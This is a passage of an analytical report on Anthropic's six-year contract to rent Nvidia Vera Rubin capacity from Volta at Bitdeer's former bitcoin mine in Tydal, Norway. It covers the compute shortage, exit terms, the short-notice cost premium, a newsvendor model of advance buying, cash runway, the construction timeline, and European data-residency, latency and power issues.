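That figure is probably too high because it assumes that every machine serves paying customers, while Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on serving customers in 2026. A more cautious estimate uses the company's average revenue in the third quarter, which was about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, the $139 million a month it would pay Volta would correspond to about $240 million a month in revenue. Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and other expenses from the difference,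 but an early opening looks worthwhile on either estimate.

Outside capital helps explain how Anthropic could get this capacity, but not why it wanted it. Volta took on the borrowing and the longer lease, and Anthropic accepted the risk that lenders would refuse to lend to Volta.

Anthropic may not have had a special reason to choose Volta over similar companies. Stanciuc called deals like this routine for Anthropic and said it was buying capacity almost everywhere it could. A company that accepts most credible offers of power and chips will end up with some suppliers as young as Volta. Anthropic most likely signed because Volta could offer Nvidia capacity on a site with power by early 2027.

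### How Google and OpenAI compare

Google designs its own chips and owns many of its data centres, but it still agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX, at more than twice the hourly price in Anthropic's first SpaceX agreements. Microsoft, which also owns data centres, rented capacity from Nscale. Both companies rent compute to Anthropic, so their search for outside capacity is strong evidence that the shortage was general and not just a result of Anthropic's poor forecast. However, Google and Microsoft rent capacity to supplement what they own, while Anthropic rents nearly everything.

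OpenAI resembles Anthropic more closely because it also depends heavily on outside suppliers. Ojha described both developers as central to the large cloud companies' order books. According to Epoch AI, the financing platform behind Anthropic's TPU leases is also meant for OpenAI, and the platform's founders want it to support more than 20 gigawatts for several AI developers by 2028.

OpenAI seems to have entered 2026 with more capacity. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, an interviewee said OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, offered more usage for the money than Claude Code because OpenAI had had more money and "simply" had more compute. Revenue figures support this explanation. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, while Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so OpenAI could commit to more capacity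 before the shortage. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's within months, and it had to find compute for a much larger business than it had planned, which helps explain why it turned to so many smaller suppliers.

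## What a six-year commitment implies about expected demand

If Anthropic agreed to pay for the computers at Tydal for six years, that is probably weak evidence that it expects to need them until about the end of 2032. Volta's lenders and the working life of the chips probably set the length, and Anthropic could sensibly have signed for six years while expecting to need the capacity for four. The evidence would be strong only if Anthropic chose the length itself and could have covered a shorter need more cheaply.

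### Why six years

Anthropic's contract lasts as long as the loan for Volta's GPUs. If the contract were only three years long, Volta's lenders would have had to count on another customer renting three-year-old chips at a price high enough to repay the rest of the loan.

The lengths of Anthropic's other contracts fit this explanation. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The life of the equipment can explain this difference, because a power plant lasts for decades while an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years. Anthropic needs the power and the chips for the same work, so expected demand cannot explain why the contracts differ in length.

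SpaceX did not need a long contract to pay for its machines because it had already installed many of the GPUs and borrows on its own credit. In June, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It gave Google and Reflection AI, another AI developer, similar exit rights, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The supplier's need for financing therefore explains the difference between SpaceX's short notice period and Volta's six-year term better than Anthropic's demand forecasts do.

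Lenders also want more than Anthropic's promise to pay. On 26 October, a group including Bank of America and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to absorb the losses if Anthropic defaults, as Dina reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

Anthropic still had to decide whether a six-year contract at Volta's price was worthwhile. Suppose that short-term compute costs 50% more than the same compute under a long contract. Renting Volta's capacity short-term would cost $2.5 billion a year, so the $10 billion contract would be cheaper if Anthropic needed the capacity for more than four years. The break-even point is 5.4 years with an 11% premium and 2.8 years at the hourly price Google pays SpaceX, which is a little over twice Volta's.

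These figures assume the short-term price stays the same. If it started 50% above Volta's price and fell by 10% a year as the chips aged, the break-even point would be nearly five years. If it fell by 20% a year, six years of short-term rental would cost about $9.2 billion, less than the contract. By signing, Anthropic was therefore betting both that chips would stay scarce and that it would have work for them.

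### How Anthropic can leave its contracts

A long contract is weaker evidence of expected demand if the customer can leave early. Sean and Zinner report the terms for the three hyperscalers, and Cape Fear Advisors reports those for SpaceX.

| Supplier | Length | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ten years | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
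| Google | Just over seven years | Only after a similar breach by Google |
| Microsoft | Just under seven years | After a similar breach, or block by block for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Volta | Six years | Apparently unpublished |

Anthropic cannot leave Google or Amazon just because demand falls, and it would still owe them the true-up payments. Microsoft's clause protects Anthropic against late delivery. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

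The companies kept the 90-day notice period in the SpaceX agreements through later amendments but postponed the first date for using it. By late September, the agreements' maximum value had risen from about $45 billion to $84.5 billion with the same notice period, according to a Reuters report relayed in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The October prospectus raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and the November amendment kept the 90-day clause, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

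If either company gives notice as soon as it can, the second agreement ends around the end of May 2027. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay only about $19 billion from December until then. The $120.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic expects to need from SpaceX.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could use its own right to cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, IT之家 reported. Elon Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. Palihapitiya thought Anthropic would have to accept the new contract, but it might not be able to afford it. Doubling the price would bring the bill to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX could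 still demand a smaller increase.

Volta's exit terms are probably closer to Microsoft's than to SpaceX's. If Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, its contract would be poor support for Volta's $3.7 billion GPU loan. But Anthropic would have good reason to ask for the right to leave if Volta failed to deliver, because Volta had no machines when it signed.

### What buying late cost

Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have had to order capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between early and mid-2025. Rijo reported that its revenue was still only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A plan for fivefold revenue growth over the next year would have looked bold, but it would have projected only about 40% of Anthropic's actual revenue of $17.0 billion.

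Anthropic made up part of the difference with $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic wrote in its 2 November amendment that this capacity cost "significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments", but did not say how much more. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

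These figures allow a rough estimate of the premium. At the second quarter's $2.08, Anthropic would have needed $8.2 billion of compute to earn its third-quarter revenue. It spent $9.9 billion, or $1.7 billion more. If all of that was extra cost from buying at short notice, the capacity it bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, which makes the premium about 50%.

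The true premium could easily be higher or lower. Anthropic's efficiency improved during the quarter, which would have offset some of the extra cost, and the second quarter probably already included some short-term compute from SpaceX. But Anthropic may also have used some of the new capacity for training, which brings in no revenue at first, so part of the fall to $1.72 may be unrelated to price. A premium anywhere from 25% to 100% would be unsurprising.

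SpaceX probably supplied most of this short-term compute. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That share comes to $5.03 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that it closely matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion. Neither company has confirmed that the two sums are the same money.

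Dina reported that TechCrunch blamed the weaker margin on deals with smaller cloud providers such as Nscale. This is unlikely, since Nscale's first machines for Anthropic are not due until late 2027 and Volta had not delivered anything by September. If Tydal opens on time, it should help lower Anthropic's average cost by replacing some of the short-term compute.

### How much to buy in advance

If Anthropic buys too little compute in advance, it must pay the higher short-term price for the rest, and if it buys too much, it pays for idle machines. The newsvendor model is a standard way in economics to calculate the cheapest balance. Let c be the price of a unit of compute bought in advance and s the price of a unit bought at short notice.

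Buying one more unit in advance costs c whether or not Anthropic needs it, and saves s if demand is high enough to use it. The unit is therefore worth buying if the chance of needing it is greater than c/s, so the cheapest plan covers demand up to the 1 − c/s percentile. With a 50% premium, c/s is two thirds and the plan covers demand up to the 33rd percentile. Demand would then exceed the capacity bought in advance two times out of three.

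| Short-notice premium | Cheapest percentile to cover in advance |
|---|---|
| 11% | 10th |
| 25% | 20th |
| 50% | 33rd |
| 100% | 50th |
| 200% | 67th |

A cautious plan need not cost much more. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, and a unit costs $1 in advance or $1.50 at short notice. Ordering 83 units in advance, the 33rd percentile of demand, leads to an average total cost of $116.70. Ordering 60 units, the 10th percentile, raises the average only to $120.80. Ordering 150 units, enough for any level of demand, costs $150.

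In this example, a company that bought for the 10th percentile of demand would get about 40% of its compute at short notice on average. At a 50% premium, Anthropic got about 41% of its third-quarter compute that way. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the assumed range of demand. A single quarter also cannot show whether Anthropic planned cautiously or underestimated demand.

The model assumes that short-term compute is always available. In the spring of 2026 it was not, and Anthropic had to limit customers' use of Claude. In a shortage, each missing unit costs Anthropic the revenue it would have earned. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 to serve the tokens its customers used. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Using $6.80 for s and $1 for c gives the 85th percentile. That is probably too high, because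 many customers will wait or accept a limit instead of leaving, but it shows why the shortage made Anthropic so eager to sign long contracts.

Anthropic also controls much of its own demand, since it expected to use more compute for training in 2026 than for serving customers. It can postpone training when customers need more capacity and train more when they need less. This flexibility makes a wrong forecast less expensive, but it also makes expected sales harder to estimate from the amount of compute Anthropic buys.

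Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay does not by itself cancel any minimum payments, because none of the known exit clauses covers a customer's own decision to wait. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.5 billion on compute in six weeks. It can use the idle chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, which may reduce the short-term compute it needs to buy. The delay should have little effect on Volta, since the first half of Tydal is not due to open until the end of December.

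### Amodei's 10th percentile

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reported. He said Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute and might be unable to pay its suppliers if it bought too much.

If he meant that Anthropic buys only enough compute for the 10th percentile of demand, that would be the cheapest plan under the newsvendor model only if the premium were about 11%. The third-quarter results suggest a premium closer to 50%, at which the cheapest plan would cover demand up to the 33rd percentile.

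Fear of insolvency can explain the difference. In the basic model, a dollar spent on idle machines counts the same as any other dollar, but a large enough bill could bankrupt the company. If each extra unit of advance capacity adds b to the expected cost of insolvency, the best percentile is 1 − (c + b)/s. When c is $1 and s is $1.50, raising b from zero to $0.35 lowers the best percentile from the 33rd to the 10th.

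A b of $0.35 is plausible for a company with little cash. If insolvency would destroy $500 billion of value, and an extra $10 billion of commitments raises its probability by 0.7 percentage points, the expected loss is $3.5 billion, or 35 cents per dollar committed. With more cash, the same commitments add less risk. If b fell to $0.10, the best percentile would rise to the 27th. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars in 2026, so it could reasonably buy more boldly than Amodei described in December 2025.

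However, Amodei probably meant a test of whether Anthropic could pay its bills. According to EconoTimes, the 10th-percentile scenario was meant to ensure that Anthropic could meet its obligations if demand fell short. Under that test, Anthropic could buy far more compute than it would need in a bad year. If revenue in the low scenario were $80 billion, Anthropic would need about $38 billion of compute to earn it, at $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. But the $80 billion could pay for much more compute than that, even after other expenses, and Anthropic could also draw on its cash.

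An outsider cannot tell from the Volta contract which of these Amodei meant, because a high forecast with cautious buying can lead Anthropic to buy the same amount of compute as a lower forecast with bold buying.

### What happens if revenue falls short

Anthropic's commitments rise steeply after 2027. The 10 November amendment put the amount due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 at $70.7 billion, up from $69.8 billion in the version filed eight days earlier. It put the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes. The table shows yearly averages and Volta's share, calculated from these totals and assuming that Tydal opens on schedule.

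| Period | Total due | Average per year | Due to Volta |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | About $1.0 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | About $5.4 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | About $3.6 billion |

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn reported that in June it had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, about two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, but by June these contracts covered only a small part of what it owed its suppliers.

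Customers have so far used this freedom to buy more. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers who increased their usage that quickly can also reduce it quickly, which makes revenue harder to predict. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Anthropic might lose that $1.7–2.3 billion by enforcing the policy.

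Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue for the four quarters from October 2026 would total $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, or $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace.

Anthropic has a lot of cash to cover a shortfall. Before its share listing, it held $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Sean. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements.

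The November listing raised a record $81.3 billion from 980 million shares sold at $83 each, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The banks had 30 days to buy another 147 million shares, which would add about $12.2 billion. Anthropic may have received less than $81.3 billion, because its October prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their shares and keep the proceeds. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the sale price, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic could have raised more if it had needed to.

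The reported losses make Anthropic look much closer to running out of money than it is. Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months used no cash. Mowshowitz explained that the first-half loss came from notes that investors could exchange for shares, which Anthropic had to record at a higher value as its share price rose. Computing costs cannot account for most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, although Rubio-Licht (2026) attributed it largely to them in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. The operating loss, which includes all of those costs, was only $567 million.

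This estimate of how long the cash would last starts with $213 billion, which is the cash and short-term investments plus the full $81.3 billion from the listing. Anthropic's non-compute expenses were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or about $18 billion a year, excluding share-based pay and donation charges. The estimate keeps those expenses constant and spreads the compute payments evenly within each period.

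| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall from October 2027 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33.9 billion, half the third-quarter rate | $55 billion | $102 billion | Spring 2029 |
| $67.8 billion, the third-quarter rate | $21 billion | $68 billion | Summer 2030 |
| $81.7 billion, Cape Fear Advisors' slower path, then no growth | $7 billion | $54 billion | After 2030 |

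Anthropic could therefore pay its bills in the next year even if it lost half its revenue. The risk is greatest from 2028 to 2030, when compute payments average $117 billion a year. To cover all expenses in that period, Anthropic would need about $135 billion in revenue a year, twice the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic also has ways to reduce or delay the payments. It would not owe the conditional commitments if its suppliers failed to meet the conditions, and it could end its SpaceX contract, although it is unclear how much of that contract the filed totals include. It could use Broadcom's notes to pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent, but at 9% annual interest, that debt would grow to about $65 billion after five years.

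Google's offer to buy more of Anthropic's shares is less reliable in a downturn because, according to Zinner, Google can delay the part that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to this money when it needs it most.

### What the Volta contract adds

Anthropic would need as much compute as Volta is due to provide in almost any future in which it stays in business. The $1.67 billion a year it would pay Volta is about 4% of its annualized compute spending in the third quarter. It could sensibly have signed the contract whether it expected revenue to grow tenfold by 2032 or not at all. The contract would be hard to explain only if Anthropic expected to shrink dramatically or expected compute to become much cheaper soon.

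The full schedule is better evidence of expected demand. Committing to $117 billion a year for the late 2020s would be a large risk unless Anthropic thought annual revenue of about $135 billion was quite likely. Its actual forecast is probably higher, because it also needs money for growth and unexpected costs. If it kept earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, $117 billion of compute would bring in about $200 billion.

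Even the full schedule is an imperfect guide to what Anthropic expects. About $214 billion of the commitments in the 2 November version were conditional or open to termination. The total also excluded an estimated $150–175 billion of compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The average payment falls from $117 billion to $30 billion a year after 2030 only because many contracts end and Anthropic has not yet signed new ones. The drop therefore does not show that Anthropic expects to need less compute in the 2030s, and the end of Volta's contract is likewise not a forecast for 2032.

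Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic can delay ordering chips until it knows more about its needs. Rent and power at Tydal make up about a fifth of Volta's price, so securing a similar hall without the chips would require a much smaller commitment. With Volta, Anthropic committed to the hall and the chips at the same time.

Anthropic's decision about whether to stay with SpaceX will reveal more about demand. If it stays once it can give notice, it probably still needs the capacity at SpaceX's price. If it gives notice, demand may have weakened, or it may have found cheaper compute elsewhere.

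## What Nvidia capacity in Norway adds to the other deals

If Bitdeer and Volta keep to their schedule, Anthropic will get new Nvidia machines at Tydal early in 2027, before most of its other new sites open. This early timing is probably the most valuable thing the deal adds, since several of Anthropic's other contracts also include Vera Rubin systems and nobody has shown that Anthropic chose the site because it is in Europe.

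### Construction and delivery dates

Bitdeer had finished connecting Tydal to power by September 2025, when the site was still a bitcoin mine with no AI tenant (Bitdeer, 2025). Bitdeer lists the site's electrical capacity as 225 megawatts, more than the 180 megawatts planned for AI. It has not explained the difference. It may be keeping some of the connection in reserve, since AI customers usually want spare transformers and cables that a bitcoin mine can do without.

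The halls needed much more work because Bitcoin machines are air-cooled and can stop for an hour without disrupting a service, while Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling and steady power. Bitdeer had already ordered substations and other equipment with long delivery times by December 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Lifts November Bitcoin Output* (2025). Digi.no reported that Bitdeer had removed the mining machines by the summer of 2026.

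The schedule has slipped since the spring. In March, Bitdeer (2026) expected its contractor to finish all 180 megawatts in December. The later dates, including those in Bitdeer's (2026) second-quarter results, divide the work into phases.

| Part of the site | Gross capacity | Date expected in March | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, first half | 66.5 MW | December 2026 | By 31 December 2026 |
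| Volta, second half | 66.5 MW | December 2026 | By 31 March 2027 |
| Two further halls | 47 MW | December 2026 | Second half of 2027 |

Bitdeer therefore expects to finish only 37% of the site by the original date. The first phase's date has not changed, though, and Bitdeer may have given priority to the halls with a tenant.

The latest direct report on construction, Evertiq's October article *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026), described extensive building work and repeated the two dates for Volta's halls. No change was reported when Bitdeer published its results on 10 November. As of 5 December, neither Bitdeer nor Volta had announced that any AI machines were running at Tydal.

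A shortage of money could slow the work. Bitdeer had $213.7 million of cash, including restricted cash, at the end of September, according to *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%* (Jones, 2026). In August it still had to spend about $500 million on the site. Its gross profit for the third quarter was only $10.8 million, so it probably has to borrow, sell shares or sell bitcoin to finish the second half. Late equipment deliveries are another risk. Bitdeer reported delays for electrical equipment at its mine in Massillon, Ohio, although it had ordered early for Tydal.

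Bitdeer's end-of-December date is for the halls, so Anthropic is more likely to start using the machines at Tydal in the first quarter of 2027 than in December. Volta still has to install the racks, connect them to the cooling and the network, and test them under load. It can prepare some of this in advance, but only if it has the money to buy the racks. If Volta's GPU loan failed to sell, Anthropic would probably start even later.

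Even with a short delay, Tydal would come before most of Anthropic's other new capacity. *Anthropic's $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026) dates the first AMD chips to the first half of 2027. The article appears to be machine-written, so that date is less certain than the others in the table.

| Supplier or site | Planned start | Chips |
|---|---|---|
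| SpaceX | Running since May 2026 | Nvidia, mostly older generations |
| CoreWeave | Second half of 2026 | Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Contract period began in November 2026 | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Volta at Tydal | Halls due at the end of December 2026 and March 2027 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| AMD | First half of 2027 | MI450 |
| Hut 8, Louisiana | Second quarter of 2027 | Probably TPUs |
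| Nscale, West Virginia | Late 2027 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | Late 2027 and early 2028 | – |

How much computing the head start provides matters as well as how long it lasts. If Tydal opens on schedule and Nscale's campus opens at the start of November 2027, Tydal would by then have supplied about 1,030 megawatt-months of computing (60.5 megawatts for three months, then 121 for seven). Once fully running, Nscale's 460 megawatts would supply the same amount in about ten weeks. A three-month delay at Tydal would cut the computing it supplies before Nscale opens by about a third.

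Tydal is thus a useful bridge between the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX and the much larger sites due in late 2027. Once those sites open, Tydal will be one of the smaller sites Anthropic uses.

### What Nvidia chips add

Engineers program Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, a set of software tools that Nvidia released in 2007. Most AI researchers learn to use it, and new techniques often appear first as CUDA code. Popular AI software hides many of the differences between chips, but it can still take longer to get a new technique running well on TPUs and Trainium.

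Nvidia GPUs are also available from more companies than Trainium or TPUs are. Amazon is the only company that rents out Trainium. Google rents out TPUs, and Anthropic can now also lease them through Broadcom's partners. Dozens of companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, so a customer that has tuned its software for them can choose among many more data centres.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Main programming tools | Anthropic's sources |
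|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | CUDA | Microsoft, Nscale, Volta, Lambda |
| Google TPU, Ironwood generation | 192 GB | XLA and JAX | Google, Broadcom-backed leases |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | Neuron | Amazon |
| AMD MI450 | 432 GB | ROCm | AMD |

With more memory per chip, engineers can split each copy of a model across fewer chips, which then spend less time passing results to each other. AMD's chip has the most memory, so memory alone would not be a reason to prefer Nvidia. It would not rule out TPUs or Trainium either, since Google and Amazon connect large numbers of these chips closely together.

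Anthropic needs CUDA less than most Nvidia customers do, because it has run Claude on TPUs and Trainium for years and has engineers who write code for both. It could probably serve a customer in Norway just as well with either chip. For Anthropic, the practical benefit of Nvidia chips is that neoclouds have them available to rent and new capacity needs little new software.

Running several kinds of chip also lets Anthropic compare them when something goes wrong. In August and September 2025, a fault in the software that prepares programs for TPUs made some of Claude's answers worse. Such a fault does not affect Nvidia machines, so Anthropic could in principle move requests to them while engineers look for the cause. This requires spare Nvidia capacity, and Tydal would add some.

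Work tuned for Vera Rubin should also move fairly easily between suppliers. If Volta delivered late, Anthropic could run the same code on Microsoft's Vera Rubin machines, provided Microsoft had any free. Moving the work to SpaceX's older H100 GPUs would take more effort. They also use CUDA, but they have less memory and do not support the lowest-precision arithmetic that makes Rubin so fast.

Other deals also include Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, so the chip does not make the Volta deal distinctive. Nscale is due to supply nearly four times as much Vera Rubin capacity as Volta. Microsoft's contract includes these systems, and 22V Research described Lambda's deal as a Vera Rubin contract. CoreWeave also has Vera Rubin racks, but it has not disclosed which Nvidia systems Anthropic will use.

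Volta could still be one of the first to supply Anthropic with Vera Rubin machines in large numbers. Whether it is first depends on how soon Microsoft and CoreWeave deliver theirs, and neither has published a delivery date for Anthropic.

Nvidia may have influenced the choice of site more than any technical need of Anthropic's did. Haakon Bryhni, who chairs Tydal Data Center, told Digi.no that close cooperation with Nvidia had been important in winning the contract. In March 2026, before signing a lease with Volta, Bitdeer had also arranged to convert the site to Nvidia's reference design, a standard plan for halls that house its machines. The building therefore already suited the chips Volta wanted to install.

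### What a European location can offer

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied there since 2018. A French or German company can therefore send personal data to Tydal under the same rules that apply within the EU, without the extra legal basis it needs to send the data to the United States.

The GDPR does not require companies to keep personal data in Europe. Data residency is a supplier's promise about which countries it will keep or process data in. Most demands for it come from customers' own policies, contracts and public procurement rules. Banks, hospitals and government agencies are the most likely to ask for it. Some may insist on the EU itself, which would exclude Norway.

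A residency promise can cover storage, processing or both. When a user sends Claude a document, Anthropic could process it and generate the answer at Tydal but store a copy of the conversation in the United States. That would satisfy a customer that only asked about processing. To promise storage in Europe as well, Anthropic would have to keep the records, backups and safety logs there.

Storing data in Norway would not put it beyond the reach of American authorities. Under the US CLOUD Act, a court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Anthropic is American, so European customers who want full legal independence from the United States would still have a reason to choose a European developer. Volta and Bitdeer have no reported role in handling conversations, and encryption could keep both companies from reading them.

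Since January 2025, data centre operators in Norway have had to register with the national communications authority and meet security requirements. But the EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the chips are, so running Claude in Norway would not change Anthropic's main duties under it.

#### Anthropic's regional promises and other European capacity

In February 2026 Anthropic began letting developers require that its newest models process their requests only in the United States, at 10% above the normal price. It offered no equivalent option for Europe at the time. Companies that needed European processing could buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which offer it from data centres in the EU.

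Anthropic therefore had some access to European capacity before the Volta deal, but Amazon and Google controlled it. Neither has published how many megawatts it uses to run Claude in Europe. Microsoft also sells Claude and has rented Vera Rubin machines in Portugal from Nscale, but there is no evidence that Microsoft will use them for Anthropic's models.

Park called Volta the anchor of Anthropic's European footprint, which is fair if it refers to dedicated sites. Tydal is the only European site among the contracts whose locations are public. Nscale is based in London, but its campus is in West Virginia, and the Fluidstack and TeraWulf sites are also in the United States.

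With Tydal, Anthropic could offer European processing directly instead of through a competitor, keeping the customer relationship and not sharing the revenue with a cloud company. It would probably need a second European site to guarantee this reliably. If Tydal had to shut down, Anthropic could either reject requests from customers with a European guarantee or send them to spare capacity at Amazon or Google.

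Neither Anthropic nor Volta has announced that Tydal is reserved for European users. The closest statement is from Bryhni, who represents the landlord's subsidiary. He told Digi.no that the American customer would supply AI services to Europe and would have many customers in Norway, but he was describing an expected use. His remark is consistent with a site that serves European customers first and runs other work on idle machines.

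#### Response time

A European site would also shorten the distance that requests travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. Tydal is roughly 1,450 kilometres from Frankfurt in a straight line, so a round trip takes at least 15 milliseconds. Virginia, home to many American data centres, is about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 65 milliseconds. Cables follow longer routes, which adds time in both cases.

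Saving 50 milliseconds is hard to notice when Claude takes several seconds to write an answer. It matters more for spoken conversation and for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent that makes 100 calls to the model, one after another, would save about five seconds. Anthropic would be unlikely to sign a $10 billion contract for that alone.

The site has the network to serve distant users. Bryhni told Digi.no that Tydal Data Center had leased dark fibre in many directions. Dark fibre is cable without transmission equipment, so the lessee can install its own and choose how much traffic to carry. Several Norwegian fibre companies also have connections in the building.

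### Power, climate and local politics

Tydal has two grid connections, which make it more suitable for AI than most former Bitcoin mines. If one fails or needs repair, the other may be able to keep the machines running. W.Media reported the two connections and the use of local hydropower, but not whether each connection can carry the full load or whether both depend on the same regional lines. They would give less protection if they shared a substation further away.

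Electricity in Trøndelag is usually cheaper than in southern Norway. The Nordic market divides the country into price areas, and central Norway has plenty of hydropower but limited capacity to send it south. Power at Tydal may therefore cost less than the $50 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier, although grid charges and taxes add to the market price. At $30, Volta would save about $23 million a year, just over 1% of what Anthropic is due to pay.

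Hydropower can also make the electricity price less predictable. A dry year reduces production, and new transmission lines to the south or to Sweden could bring local prices closer to those elsewhere. Because Volta reimburses Bitdeer for electricity, Volta would pay for any increase, or Anthropic would if its contract with Volta passes the increase on.

Cool air could be worth more than cheap power because it leaves more of the site's electricity for computers. Tydal's expected ratio of total power to computer power is 1.1, which would give Volta 121 megawatts for computers. At a ratio of 1.3, Volta would have 102. At Volta's price, the 19-megawatt difference would bring in about $260 million a year before the cost of the machines.

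But Norway's climate explains only part of this difference. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack to use cooling water as warm as 45°C, so operators in many warmer places can also cool it without refrigeration for most of the year. This makes a cold location less of an advantage than it was for older, air-cooled machines.

The whole 180-megawatt campus will use about half as much electricity as Trondheim, Norway's third-largest city, according to an estimate by Bryhni reported by Evertiq. At full power all year, it would use about 1.6 terawatt-hours. Much of this is not new demand, since the bitcoin mine already had a larger connection.

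Such large electricity users have caused disputes elsewhere in Norway. In 2023 the ammunition maker Nammo complained that a data centre for TikTok had taken the spare power Nammo needed to expand its main factory. Bitcoin mines have been even less popular, because they create few jobs and their fans can be loud. In June 2025 the Norwegian government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centres that use the most power-intensive methods of mining cryptocurrency.

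Closing a bitcoin mine can also raise grid charges for other customers. Residents of Hadsel, in northern Norway, had complained for years about the noise from a local mine. When it shut down in 2024, the grid company lost its largest customer and raised charges for everyone else. Bitdeer's conversion of Tydal avoids this outcome as long as the AI tenant stays.

The municipality of Tydal, which has about 770 inhabitants, sees only benefits in the project, including more than 100 permanent jobs, Evertiq reported. Councillor Jens Arne Kvello said that a rural municipality usually has to subsidise a new employer, but that here it was the other way round. Digi.no reported slightly lower job numbers, with the staff growing from about 50 to 100, including experts employed by the customers. Tydal Data Center was also building 15 houses in the municipality and had finished nine by August.

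Bitdeer plans to use waste heat from the machines to produce food on the neighbouring property. This would help the project's local reputation but have little effect on what Anthropic gets. The greater political risk is that the national government could restrict further data centres if industry and households in central Norway begin to compete for scarce power, though it would be less likely to disconnect one already running.

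### Likely uses of the site

No published contract term specifies what Anthropic will run at Tydal. The most likely use is serving Claude to customers, with smaller training jobs when there is capacity to spare. This is an inference from the site's size and location, with some support from Bryhni's remark about services to Europe and a statement by Bitdeer's finance chief, Michael Potter. Potter said the project would bring "frontier models from a leading AI lab" into the data centre, according to W.Media. His wording fits serving better than training, but it could mean either.

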